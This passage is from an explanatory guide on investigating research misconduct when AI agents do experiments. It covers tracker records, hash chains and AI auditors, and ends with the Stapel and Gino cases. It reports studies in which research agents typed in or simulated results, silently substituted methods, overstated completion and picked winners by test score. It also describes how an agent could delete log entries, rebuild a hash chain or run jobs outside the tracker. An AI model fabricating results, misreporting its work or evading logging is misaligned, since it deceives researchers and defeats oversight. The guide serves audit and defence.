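Other recent systems add information that a misconduct committee would want. The format described in *From Prose to Properties* (2026) labels each item as human input, a model's proposal or executed work. These labels could help a committee decide whether a person or the agent chose to drop an experiment. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) cites a proposal for keeping an event's identity in the log when its contents are redacted, which would suit records about patients. There is no common format yet, so investigators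 can expect records to differ between laboratories.

### Tracing one number

Many machine learning labs already keep much of this information in an experiment tracker, a program that saves each run's settings, results, code version and software environment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls trackers the most mature tool for making such work reproducible. When an agent does the work, an auditor has to check whether the report matches the tracker.

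Suppose a paper states that an image classifier reached 87.4% accuracy. The record below would be enough to trace that figure. In it, a commit is a saved version of the code, and a hash is a checksum like the one a technician computes when copying evidence.

| Link | What the record contains | What the investigator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Table | A script that builds the table from saved results | The script takes 87.4% from run 147, and nobody typed it in |
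| Run | Run 147: finished normally, 8,740 of 10,000 test images correct | The results file still exists and has the recorded hash |
| Commit | Version 3f9c2a1, with no unsaved changes | The code at that version measures accuracy as the paper describes |
| Data hash | A hash of the file of test images | The file the laboratory hands over has the same hash |
| Seed and settings | Seed 17, with the full configuration and library versions | A new run with the same seed and settings gives 87.4% or something very close |

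Each link rules out a different explanation. If the code had uncommitted changes when the run started, the commit does not show what ran. If somebody relabelled even one test image afterwards, the data hash no longer matches. A small difference in the re-run is usually harmless, because some hardware does not add numbers in the same order every time.

The timing of a run's record matters as much as the timing of a notebook entry. In the project behind *LoopTitan* (2026), where people and AI agents studied the design of language models, the software creates each run's record before the run enters the processor queue. The record fixes the commit, any uncommitted changes, the configuration, and hashes of the data and environment. Nobody can change these details once the result is known.

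Some projects do part of the tracing for the reader. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which tests AI coding agents, comes with a file that matches each headline claim to the command that reproduces it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent whose records include one command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. Running that command is a good check on the calculations, but an investigator who doubts the stored results has to go back to the runs.

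### How a hash chain exposes a later edit

All of this depends on nobody having changed the log. Software can add entries to an append-only log but cannot alter or remove old ones. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the one before, which makes such changes detectable.

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 64 characters. A toy version is easier to follow. To get an entry's hash, multiply the previous entry's hash by 7, add the accuracy without its decimal point, and keep the last three digits. Suppose that run 147 really scored 84.7%, and that the log originally contained these entries:

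| Entry | Accuracy | Previous entry's hash, stored in this entry | This entry's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 146 | 81.2% | 000 | 812 |
| Run 147 | 84.7% | 812 | 7 × 812 + 847 = 6531, so 531 |
| Run 148 | 79.5% | 531 | 7 × 531 + 795 = 4512, so 512 |

A month later, someone changes 84.7% to 87.4% to match the paper. The hash of the entry for run 147 is now 558, the last three digits of 7 × 812 + 874 = 6558. But the entry for run 148 still contains 531, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice the mismatch.

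The forger can replace 531 with 558 in the entry for run 148. The entry's hash then becomes 7 × 558 + 795 = 4701, which gives 701 instead of 512. In a longer log, the forger would also have to recompute every later entry, which a program can do in a moment. The altered chain would then be consistent, but the forgery will still be exposed if someone outside the laboratory has a copy of the original final hash, 512.

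The outside copy is therefore essential. It also solves the problem of dating records, which the Secret Service examiners spent hundreds of hours on. If the laboratory emails the latest hash to its research integrity office every Friday, anyone can later confirm, without analyzing ink, that the log existed in that form by that Friday. A forger could easily find another entry with the same three digits under the toy rule, but finding a match under SHA-256 is not feasible in practice.

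A hash chain protects only the entries already in it. If someone deletes the entry for run 147, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. Deleting the last entry leaves a valid chain, so only an outside copy made after that entry was added can reveal the loss. The chain also cannot reveal that a run was never logged or that a result was already false when it was logged.

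### Automatic logs and an agent's own notes

Many research agents also keep notes. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra describe how they tried to have AI agents produce four machine learning papers with little human help. They told the coding agent to write a log for each session listing the work it had completed, its decisions with reasons, and the files it had created or changed. The agent had to add a new entry each time, without deleting, overwriting or summarising old ones.

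These are sensible rules for a notebook, but the agent still decides what to write and what counts as "completed". Trehan and Chopra recommend checking results against raw data, because agents that relied on written reports tended to overstate success. Like Imanishi-Kari's handwritten entries, an agent's notes can explain what a result was for and where to find it, but they cannot independently confirm it. Only a log written by the surrounding system resembles an instrument's printout, because it records commands as the agent runs them, whether or not the agent would have mentioned them.

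A single project may have both outside records and the agent's own. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an outside tracking service saved the training curves and accuracy of every job, while the agent kept a research log with an entry for each hypothesis. The agent saved a commit for each hypothesis it accepted and removed the code for those it rejected. An investigator would therefore have to rely largely on the agent's log to learn what a rejected experiment was meant to test, but could use the tracker to confirm whether the job ran and what it scored.

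Some entries in an automatic log depend on the agent more than others. A radiation counter measures the sample itself, but a tracker usually stores whatever number the agent's script sends it. If the script contains the line "accuracy = 0.874" instead of a calculation, the tracker will record an invented result with a genuine time and commit. Start and finish times, processor use and file hashes are closer to instrument readings if the system records them itself. To check the accuracy figure, the laboratory can compute it from the model's saved predictions with a separate program that the agent cannot edit. The *LoopTitan* project similarly protects its evaluation, data and configurations.

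An investigator should also ask whether software enforces each rule or the agent was only told to follow it. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* keeps its append-only records in its own directory. Its instructions forbid it to read the directories of earlier runs, but no access control prevents it from doing so. A diagram in *LoopTitan* shows which rules the code enforces and which depend on the agents. This distinction is useful to a committee because a rule that only the agent upholds is weak evidence of how the agent behaved.

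### What a complete trace leaves open

If every link in the table checks out, the investigator knows that 87.4% came from run 147, but the run may still have been worthless. If some of the test images were also in the training data, the classifier could have memorised them. The hashes would still match, and a re-run with the same seed would give 87.4% again because it would repeat the mistake. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes the general point that such records show what a system ran but not why a research claim is correct. To establish that the claim is correct, someone who knows the field has to read the code at the recorded commit, check how the agent divided the data, and ideally test the classifier on new images.

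Run 147 may also have been the best of forty attempts. Ruling this out requires a count of every run, including crashed ones. *LoopTitan* was published with 482 run records from 12 studies over 36 days. Of these records, 31 are for runs that failed or that someone stopped. The project's rules allow a repeat only after an infrastructure failure, never because a result looks wrong. *Identical Runs, Different Results* comes with a ledger that checks every count in the paper against the list of runs.

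A laboratory's own count of its runs needs to be checked against an outside record. If the tracker recorded 40 hours of processor time and the cloud provider billed for 95, the laboratory has to account for the other 55. There may be an innocent explanation, since developers run many small tests before an experiment works. A plan saved before the experiments began helps to distinguish these tests from attempts the paper should have disclosed. Even a full count misses selection within a run, such as computing ten measures of success and reporting only the best, so the investigator also has to compare the results file with the paper.

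Finally, the log may be incomplete. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that provenance does not guarantee that the recorded steps are the ones that ran. An agent with general access to a computer can start a program outside the tracker, and one that can write to its own log may be able to delete lines or rebuild its hash chain. *K-Dense BYOK* keeps its action log as a plain text file inside the project folder. If the agent can also write to that file, a committee should give the log less weight unless someone keeps a recent hash of it outside the folder.

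A stronger arrangement sends each entry immediately to storage under a different account. The logging software can add entries there but not change them, and the agent has no password for the account. The laboratory should also record the agent's commands and network traffic from outside the sandbox, so that it can detect a program started without the tracker. The people who run the laboratory could still tamper with storage they control, so if they may be respondents themselves, the institution's integrity office or an outside host should hold the account.

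## Checking the paper against the records

Once an institution has secured the records, an investigator can check whether they support the paper. For experiments done on a computer, the investigator lists every claim, finds the file that should support each one, compares the two, re-runs the code if the files leave doubt, and classifies any mismatch. Several research groups have built AI auditors that do much of this work. Their results show how often papers by research agents fail such a check and how often the auditors are wrong.

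### Working through the claims

A complete list of the paper's claims keeps the investigator from checking only the numbers that already look odd. It should include every result in the tables, text and figures, in the paper's own words. Such a list can be long. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) extracted 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers, about 48 per paper, and listed only results. An investigator should also list settings, such as the number of datasets or repetitions, because a genuine score is misleading if the paper misdescribes the experiment behind it.

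If the laboratory kept good records of which run produced each result, an investigator can quickly find the file that supports a reported number. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project whose agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their output files. Without such a ledger, the investigator has to search the code for the script that produced each table.

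In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers had to compare every number in a paper's tables with the saved results and read the logs for signs that the training runs took place. They also had to check that the code did what the paper described and that the figures came from the actual results. They could open the files but not change them.

Re-running an experiment takes longer, so an investigator should save it for claims that the files can't settle. It helps if the committee decides beforehand how close the new result has to be, so that nobody can argue afterwards that a miss was close enough. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions. The comparison between the investigated paper's method and its rival must come out the same way as before, and the method's new score must be within a fixed percentage of the published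 one. With a tolerance of 1%, a published accuracy of 87.4% would allow anything from 86.5% to 88.3%.

The auditor should also keep a record of the audit. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for AI agents that re-run conference papers, requires a logbook with pages for the claims, which the agent fills in as it works. A respondent needs an equally detailed record of the audit to answer its findings.

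### Six possible verdicts

FabScore, the auditor that Chen and colleagues built, follows this procedure. A coding agent (an AI system that can read, write and run software) first extracts the paper's claims. It then looks for contradictions between the paper, the code and the saved results without running any code. If that doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts.

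| Verdict | What the auditor found | Share of 6,978 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or its output supports the claim | 50.0% | |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data named in the paper | 1.4% | A paper reported gains of 15–30% on real datasets, but the code held only typed-in scores and a comment about creating synthetic data |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% | A paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but the script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 |
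| Result fabrication | The code produced a different value | 3.0% | A paper reported a change of about 10 percentage points, but the results file had 2.2 |
| No code files | The auditor found nothing relevant | 28.8%, together with the next row | |
| Insufficient evidence | The auditor found some relevant material, but too little to decide | | |

If a claim has several faults, FabScore records only the one that occurred earliest in the experiment, so a result that came from invented data and was then miscopied into the paper counts only as data fabrication.

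The three fabrication verdicts add up to 21.2% of claims. In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, typed-in or simulated values replaced part of an experiment. Of the result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with logs or files the agent had already saved, and 10.2% conflicted with a re-run. An investigator who has the saved results can therefore find most misreported numbers without running any code.

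False claims appeared in 10% of the papers from FARS, a 2026 research system. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as the main authors, they appeared in 59.3% of the accepted papers sampled and 81.5% of the rejected ones, even though people had been involved in the work.

"Fabrication" has a broader meaning here than in the HHS rule. About a quarter of the experiment fabrications were wrong formulas or faulty calculations of a score, and a few were ordinary bugs. Some of these would be honest errors if a person had made them. FabScore can show that the paper and the code disagree, but it does not assess anyone's state of mind.

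Zhang and colleagues told their reviewers to reject a paper if its source code was missing without explanation. FabScore's instructions are more cautious. They forbid a verdict of fabrication based only on missing code or files, and require visible evidence that contradicts the paper. A journal can reasonably reject a paper for unexplained missing code, but a misconduct committee has to prove its case and should follow FabScore's rule.

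To test FabScore, six AI researchers checked the fabrications it had reported in 30 papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 reported with Claude Code as the coding agent, and 270 of the 337 reported with Codex. In 54 cases, Codex flagged experiment fabrication where the researchers thought there was too little evidence to decide. Nobody searched the papers for fabrications that FabScore missed, so the true rate in these papers could be higher than 21.2%.

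### Shortcuts that produce plausible numbers

Yu and colleagues looked at how such mismatches arise by studying 30 runs in which AI agents tried to reproduce published machine learning experiments. They found at least one of five faults in 17 of the runs.

| Fault | What happened in one run | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | The agent tested one of three required configurations, skipped the comparison methods and claimed full validation | 16 |
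| Undisclosed change of procedure | A trained model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch, which made the comparison invalid | 6 |
| Missing method | A text-generating component failed, so the agent used a simple text lookup that matched the expected scores | 5 |
| Conclusion reversed by small scale | The agent ran the experiment at such a small scale that a simpler model beat the one the original paper favoured | 4 |
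| Mislabelled output | The agent saved correct scores under names that the checking software did not recognise | 2 |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. Mislabelled output is a filing mistake, and a small experiment is legitimate if the report states its size. The text lookup is the most deceptive, because its scores look like results from a method that never ran.

Comparing numbers cannot catch that kind of substitution. Yu and colleagues' system also checks whether the code contains the required components and whether the experiment's logic tests the claim. When they switched off the numerical check, the average quality score of the reproductions fell by 0.7 points from 44.2, compared with a fall of 5.5 points when they switched off the logic check. This evidence is indirect because the score rates the whole reproduction and does not count the faults each check caught.

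Many of the incomplete experiments and undisclosed changes followed a technical obstacle, such as a shortage of memory or time. An investigator can therefore search the transcript for memory errors, timeouts and failed downloads, and compare the code before and after each one. If the agent changed the experiment at that point, the investigator can then check whether the paper mentions the change.

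### Papers that look better than their files

Zhang and colleagues compared three coding agents in ResearchArena, a project published in May 2026. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on K2.5. The agents wrote 39 papers each, 117 in total, in 13 areas of computer science. Newer models have since superseded all three models, so the results below apply only to those versions.

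| Agent | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with false references | Average score from the manuscript alone | Average score with access to the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 4.24 | 3.38 |

Two of the researchers examined each paper and its files. They counted a paper as a mismatch if its numbers differed from the saved results, or if the code lacked a component the paper described or used a different setting. One Claude Code paper reported tests of 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. The script for a Kimi Code paper contained the target values and generated "results" by sampling randomly around them.

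Codex's low rate came partly from attempting less. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, against 13.2 for Kimi Code, and 41% of its papers had too little evidence for their subject. A paper with fewer experiments has fewer places for a mismatch, so this rate alone does not show which agent does better research.

The scores are on a ten-point scale. All three averages fell once reviewers could open the workspace, but access to the files may not be the only reason, because the reviewers also changed. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored the manuscripts, while three coding agents scored the papers with their files. Reviewers differed greatly in severity. For the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average of 2.89 and Kimi Code 5.69, a gap more than three times the largest fall in the table. The file-by-file inspection is better evidence than these scores that the papers were unreliable.

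Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in reviews of the Agents4Science papers. FabScore flagged 1,027 claims in 38 of the papers as fabricated, but AI reviewers raised concerns about only 142 of these claims. Most of the reviews that raised concerns had noticed contradictions within the paper.

### Testing agents on an invented task

With a published dataset, it is hard to tell whether an AI model solved the problem or had seen the answers in training. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, avoided this problem by inventing a task. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The research agent has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

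Luo and colleagues gave this task to two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one experiment they tested whether the systems would "peek" at the test data, the examples set aside for the final score. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a program that learnt the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the program had trained on the test data.

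The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of those. The cause was that the system had used only part of the supplied data or had invented a dataset, not that it had peeked. Its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one of its 20 runs and invented data in another, and neither paper mentioned it. According to the log, it invented the data to make training or prototyping faster. That run scored 66%, below its limit of 70%, so an investigator who checked only suspiciously good results would have missed it.

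The paper's results show no case of either system looking at test data during training. Kasirzadeh (2025) wrongly said in a talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems did this, and the published summary repeats the error.

Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems chose what to report. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly, but when its instructions included the best previous score for each dataset, the share of its picks from the easiest group rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. Neither system seemed to favour the more flattering of two equally valid measures, but when one of them came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory always reported only that one. An investigator who suspects cherry-picking should therefore read the prompt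 first, since the order of a list may explain the choice.

### Choosing the winner by its test score

A result can match its file exactly and still mislead because of how the agent selected it. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and pick one to develop further or report. They should pick using training data and validation data (a separate set for comparing versions during development), and use the test data only at the end.

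To see whether the systems followed this practice, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidates each. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. Each system made 200 choices under each condition, ten per project.

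| System and candidate | Chosen with the original scores | Chosen with test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2, best-trained candidate | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst-trained candidate | 0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, best-trained candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst-trained candidate | 1.0% | 10.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst-trained candidate almost half the time. The reversal would have made no difference if the systems had ignored the test scores.

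This kind of selection inflates the published score even when every run is genuine. Suppose an agent trains 40 versions of a classifier, all of them truly 80% accurate, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Their scores will vary by chance, and if their errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 82.7%. To detect this, an investigator needs the records of the other 39 versions and the rule the software used to choose among all 40.

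### What an auditor gains from logs and code

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI auditor could detect four flaws: a poor choice of datasets, use of test data in training, misuse of measures, and selection by test score. They assembled 200 cases for each flaw, half with it and half without. The auditor, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, received either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

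The auditor was right in 51% of cases with the paper alone, which is about chance, and in 74% with the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for detecting test data in training, from 45.5% to 80%, because the code shows how a program divided its data and a manuscript seldom does.

Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws by hand because the systems had produced too few. For example, they edited code so that the training data included the test data, and changed the logs to match. The auditor's instructions also described the flaw to look for. Real cases could be harder, because the flaws may be subtler and nobody knows in advance which kind to expect. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

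### How often a flag is right

The 74% accuracy comes from an experiment in which half of the papers were flawed. A flag is weaker grounds for suspicion when flaws are less common among the papers under examination.

With logs and code, the auditor flagged 78.3% of flawed papers (its true-positive rate) and 30% of sound ones (its false-positive rate). Suppose it examines 1,000 papers, of which 200 are flawed:

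- It flags 78.3% of the 200 flawed papers, which is about 157.
- It also flags 30% of the 800 sound papers, which is 240.
- Of the 397 flagged papers, 157 are flawed, so a flag is right about 40% of the time.

From the paper alone, the auditor flagged 47% of flawed papers and 44.3% of sound ones. At those rates, in a set of 1,000 papers with 200 flawed, the auditor would flag 94 flawed papers and about 354 sound ones, so about 21% of the flagged papers would be flawed. Since 20% of all the papers were flawed, an investigator would learn almost nothing from a flag.

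The general formula, where *p* is the proportion of flawed papers, is:

share of flags that are right = (*p* × true-positive rate) ÷ (*p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

The next table applies it to several values of *p*, three of which are the mismatch rates from ResearchArena. Luo and colleagues' auditor looked for different flaws, so the table only illustrates how much the answer can vary.

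| Proportion of flawed papers | Flags that are right, paper alone | Flags that are right, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (ResearchArena's rate for Codex) | 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% | 40% |
| 31% (Claude Code) | 32% | 54% |
| 77% (Kimi Code) | 78% | 90% |

More than about 28% of comparable papers must be flawed before a flag from this auditor, on its own, makes a flaw more likely than not. Even then, the committee would have to establish who was responsible and what their state of mind was.

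Running several checks makes a false alarm more likely. Luo and colleagues' auditor had false-positive rates of 22% to 42% across the four flaws. If the false positives were independent, a paper with none of the flaws would have about a 77% chance of being flagged for at least one.

### False accusations

An audit from the Agents4Science conference shows how out-of-date knowledge can cause a false alarm. On 14 October 2025, Claude Code examined a submission about a system that writes fake papers to test AI reviewers. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rates the submission as high risk, partly because its settings named the models "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1". OpenAI had released all four by then, but Claude Code concluded that OpenAI offered no such models and listed the names as a critical problem.

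The audit also contained fair criticisms. The submission had no experimental results, only a link to an anonymous website, and it lacked the code for calculating the paper's statistics. Claude Code recommended asking for both before reaching a conclusion. But the audit's list of red flags labels both the allegation of non-existent models and the missing results "critical", so a committee that relied on the labels would have taken them equally seriously.

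FabScore could make the same mistake, because its rules count a model name that has never existed in its stated source as experiment fabrication. Before repeating such an allegation, an investigator should look up the name in the provider's list of models for the date of the experiment.

Even a correctly identified mismatch between a paper and its code may be unremarkable, because such mismatches are common. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI auditor to check 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading machine learning conference. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, and half of those papers had seven or more. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. Most of the discrepancies involved incomplete code or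 differences between the described method and the code.

These results are relevant to the HHS requirement that misconduct depart significantly from accepted practice. A respondent whose code omits one minor setting could point out that many conference papers do the same, although a common practice is not always an accepted one. This defence would not help an author whose script generates results at random.

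A failed re-run is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes an event where participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 conference papers. For 242 of the papers, about 11%, independent teams reached conflicting results. Reduced-scale tests and missing files complicated the work. A committee whose re-run fails should check that the auditor used the original data, settings and scale, and ask a second person to repeat the re-run.

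Requiring each finding to cite a line of code or a saved value also helps, because a person can then open the file and check whether the auditor is right. The respondent should be able to check too, and may know of a later correction or a second results file that the auditor overlooked.

### What an audit costs

AI agents have made a first check fairly cheap. For the event that Abid describes, Hugging Face offered the first 750 eligible participants $20 each in computing credit. Zhao (2026), in *Researchers presented 6000 papers at a major meeting*, reported for *Science* that the winner managed cybersecurity risk at a bank and was not an AI researcher.

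People's time is more expensive. In the example of 1,000 papers, suppose a person needs two hours to check each flag. With logs and code, the 397 flags would take 794 hours, or about five hours for each flawed paper found. From the papers alone, the 448 flags would take 896 hours, or nearly ten hours for each flawed paper found. The auditor would miss 106 flawed papers when working from the papers alone, compared with 43 when it has logs and code. A journal that requires logs and code saves staff time, although authors have to prepare the files.

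A committee investigating one paper can be more thorough than a journal screening thousands. It makes sense to start with the claims on which the paper's conclusion depends, compare them with the saved results, and read the code that produced those results before re-running the experiment. If training the model again would be too expensive, the committee can often repeat only the final test on the saved model, which takes far less computing power. That would reveal a false test score, but not whether the agent trained the model as the paper describes.

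## Interviewing the accused researcher and colleagues

Records seldom show who changed a number or why, so a committee also has to question people.

### The rules for interviews

Under the HHS rule, interview requirements depend on the stage of the case. During the initial assessment, the institution should not notify or interview the respondent, according to the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Interviews* (2026), though the research integrity officer may talk to the complainant, the person who made the allegation. During the inquiry, interviews are optional. During the investigation, the institution must interview every respondent and complainant, and any other available person it has reasonably identified as having relevant information, including witnesses the respondent names.

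HHS first proposed requiring institutions to transcribe interviews at every stage. Commenters objected that this would discourage people from making allegations and add to the institutions' work, and HHS limited the requirement to the investigation. The guidance still recommends that the officer take notes of earlier conversations and consider asking the interviewee to confirm them.

During the investigation, the institution must record and transcribe each interview. It must also number every exhibit and refer to it by that number, so that readers of the transcript can tell which of two nearly identical spreadsheets a witness is discussing. The interviewee then receives the transcript and may correct transcription errors, such as a misheard chemical name, but should not add, change or delete a statement, even if a respondent regrets having said "I ran the assay myself".

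The respondent may not sit in on the witnesses' interviews but must receive the transcripts, a requirement introduced by the 2024 rule. Three specialists, including a former director of ORI, warned in Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* (2024) that this could deter junior scientists from giving evidence against senior ones. The institution may redact a transcript to protect a witness, but in a laboratory of five people the respondent will probably still recognise the witness from details such as who worked weekends. Without the transcripts, though, the respondent could hardly answer the testimony.

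ORI suggests that it can be advisable to interview the complainant first, then the witnesses, and the respondent last. By then the committee knows what to ask and can compare the respondent's answers with the others' accounts. It is also less likely to need a second interview, although it may have to go back to a witness if the respondent raises something new. ORI discourages leading or accusatory questions. "Why did you change the readings?" assumes what the committee has to decide, whereas "How did the readings get from the counter into this table?" lets the respondent give an innocent explanation.

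### What an interview adds to the records

EBSA's *Conducting and Documenting Interviews* lists what benefits investigators at the US Department of Labor can gain from interviews: unrecorded information, explanations of entries in the records, and sometimes an admission. A misconduct committee wants the same things, starting with the location of the records. In the Gino case, Harvard told its forensic firm that Gino had said where the Qualtrics file was and identified it as the raw data for the 2020 paper. An outsider might not have known which of several files to open.

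Interviewees can also tell the committee who did what. An author list does not show who entered the data, and several members of a laboratory may share one login. A student can often quickly say who entered the data, and the committee can then check the answer against emails and file dates.

The respondent's explanation is useful even if it is false, because the committee can test it. Suppose a respondent says that an assistant removed 14 participants who had failed an attention check. The committee can look for the check in the questionnaire, count the people who failed it and ask the assistant. Establishing the respondent's state of mind depends even more on questioning. To find recklessness, for example, a committee needs to know what the respondent had heard about a risk and when, and the respondent may have heard it in a corridor conversation.

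The committee can ask respondents to explain the method they claim to have used. Someone who ran an experiment can usually describe details that the paper leaves out, such as which step kept failing or how long each sample took. A respondent who made the experiment up has to invent these details, which gives the committee more to check. This test works badly for a senior author who never did the bench work, and for anyone questioned about an experiment from ten years ago.

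### The Stapel case: what junior colleagues knew

Diederik Stapel was a leading social psychologist and a faculty dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In late August 2011, three young researchers told the head of his department that they suspected him of falsifying data. They had watched him for months and gathered enough detail to show that something was wrong. Stapel confessed to the university's rector. Tilburg and two of his former employers, the universities of Amsterdam and Groningen, each appointed a committee. The Levelt, Drenth and Noort Committees published their joint report, *Falende wetenschap* (*Flawed Science*), in 2012.

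The committees interviewed the whistleblowers, current and former doctoral students, co-authors, colleagues and administrators. The Groningen committee also sent co-authors a questionnaire asking how the data for each paper had been produced and what part Stapel had played. The answers mattered because Stapel had kept the data to himself. Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* summarises the findings that he would claim to run a study alone or with an unknown assistant, then hand the collaborator a processed data file that he had often made up entirely. Collaborators tended to see this as a service. When one student kept asking for the raw data, Stapel accused the student of questioning his abilities as a renowned professor.

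Stapel also told students in Tilburg that he could have a study run in Groningen, and students in Groningen that he could have it done in the Tilburg laboratory. Each story sounded reasonable to the people who heard it. Committees that could question people at both universities could notice the pattern. They examined such studies with extra care, as they did experiments in schools, many of which Stapel admitted had never taken place.

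Before the three whistleblowers came forward, three other young researchers had reported irregularities in Stapel's datasets to faculty managers, and two professors had noticed data that looked too good to be true. None of these warnings led to action. Investigators in later inquiries should therefore ask who complained about the respondent before, and to whom.

The interviews also protected innocent people from suspicion. Whenever the questionnaires, data file and paper did not match, the committees asked the co-authors whether anything other than manipulation could explain it. In most cases there was a good explanation, or the cause was sloppiness or poor reporting. The committees inferred fabrication only in the remaining cases. Sometimes the co-authors' information led a committee to change its provisional verdict on a paper. Stapel could also comment on the verdicts, but his comments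 never changed one.

The committees considered Stapel's confession almost sufficient grounds for declaring a paper fraudulent, but they still examined all the available material. He had marked the fraudulent papers on a list from memory, was in poor health, and warned that he could be wrong. He might have marked sound papers or missed fraudulent ones. The committees later asked him again about unmarked papers that their own analysis suggested were fraudulent.

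Stapel said that, as far as he could remember, he had not committed fraud during his years in Amsterdam. No original data from that period survived, so the Amsterdam committee had to rely on improbable statistics in the papers. It reported strong indications of fraud in some of them but stressed that these did not amount to legal proof. According to Willem Levelt, who chaired the coordinating committee, the three committees examined 137 publications in total and found 55 fraudulent, with serious evidence of fraud in ten more.

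### The Gino case: testing the respondent's explanations

At Harvard, by contrast, Francesca Gino denied everything. Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, found her responsible for misconduct on all five allegations, though they were not unanimous on one. They had interviewed Gino and six of her collaborators, according to Byrne (2024), in *Harvard Business School's Damning Unsealed Report On Francesca Gino*. None of the collaborators had seen her manipulate data. All said they had never doubted the data and had no evidence that she pressed staff for particular results. This is only weak evidence in her favour, since a co-author who never opens the raw file would notice nothing whether or not she had manipulated it.

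Gino's replies corrected one of the committee's mistakes. At the inquiry stage, the committee had told her that the number of participants in a data file did not match the paper. She pointed out that it had looked up the number for a different study, and the committee agreed there was no anomaly. But it concluded that neither her written response nor her interview in February 2022 explained the other discrepancies.

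One of her two explanations in the investigation was that research assistants had made honest mistakes while coding or cleaning the data. The committee found no persuasive evidence of this. In the 2020 study of people who wrote about their hopes or duties, Simmons counts 168 altered rows and argues that the changes favoured the hypothesis too strongly to be innocent. A careless assistant would probably make errors both for and against the hypothesis.

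Her other explanation was that somebody had tampered with the data. For the 2020 study, she suggested that someone with her login had changed the file in her Qualtrics account after publication, which would make the file she had posted online the genuine one. This can be tested because the participants had both rated how "dirty" or "inauthentic" a networking event made them feel and described their feelings in a few words. Simmons compared the words with the ratings in the 104 rows where these ratings differed between the files. In the Qualtrics file, people who gave worse ratings wrote more negative words, but in the posted file the relationship was reversed. For example, one participant who had written "dirty" was recorded in the posted file as rating the event not dirty at all.

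If Gino's account were true, an intruder would have changed nonsensical answers into sensible ones. Simmons's comparison is strong evidence that the Qualtrics file was the original. He was a defendant in Gino's lawsuit, but he published his data and code, so others can repeat the comparison.

The committee considered who else might have altered the other file. Gino named a co-author as the most likely culprit and claimed the co-author was angry with her. The committee read a large volume of emails and found tension among the paper's authors, but none between Gino and the co-author. The co-author said in a statement reported by The Harvard Crimson that the claims had "no basis in reality". The committee also thought it highly implausible that malicious outsiders had falsified data in four studies.

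A later Harvard hearing committee used similar reasoning on a 2012 study whose paper forms no longer existed. Poets&Quants (2025) reports that the committee compared two versions of the data and found that all but one of the differences strengthened the study's conclusions. The committee thought it implausible that anyone but Gino would have been working with the second version.

Gino still denies misconduct. The Harvard Crimson's *Battling in Court and on Campus* reports that she wrote that she did not know for sure what had happened in one disputed study, and that she suggested assistants had mixed up paper records. Her objections to the procedure deserve attention from anyone running an inquiry. According to Byrne, Harvard barred her from contacting research assistants or co-authors to defend herself, and it had already taken her computer. Three of the four papers were also older than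 the policy's six-year limit, but Harvard relied on the policy's exception for work that a respondent had since cited.

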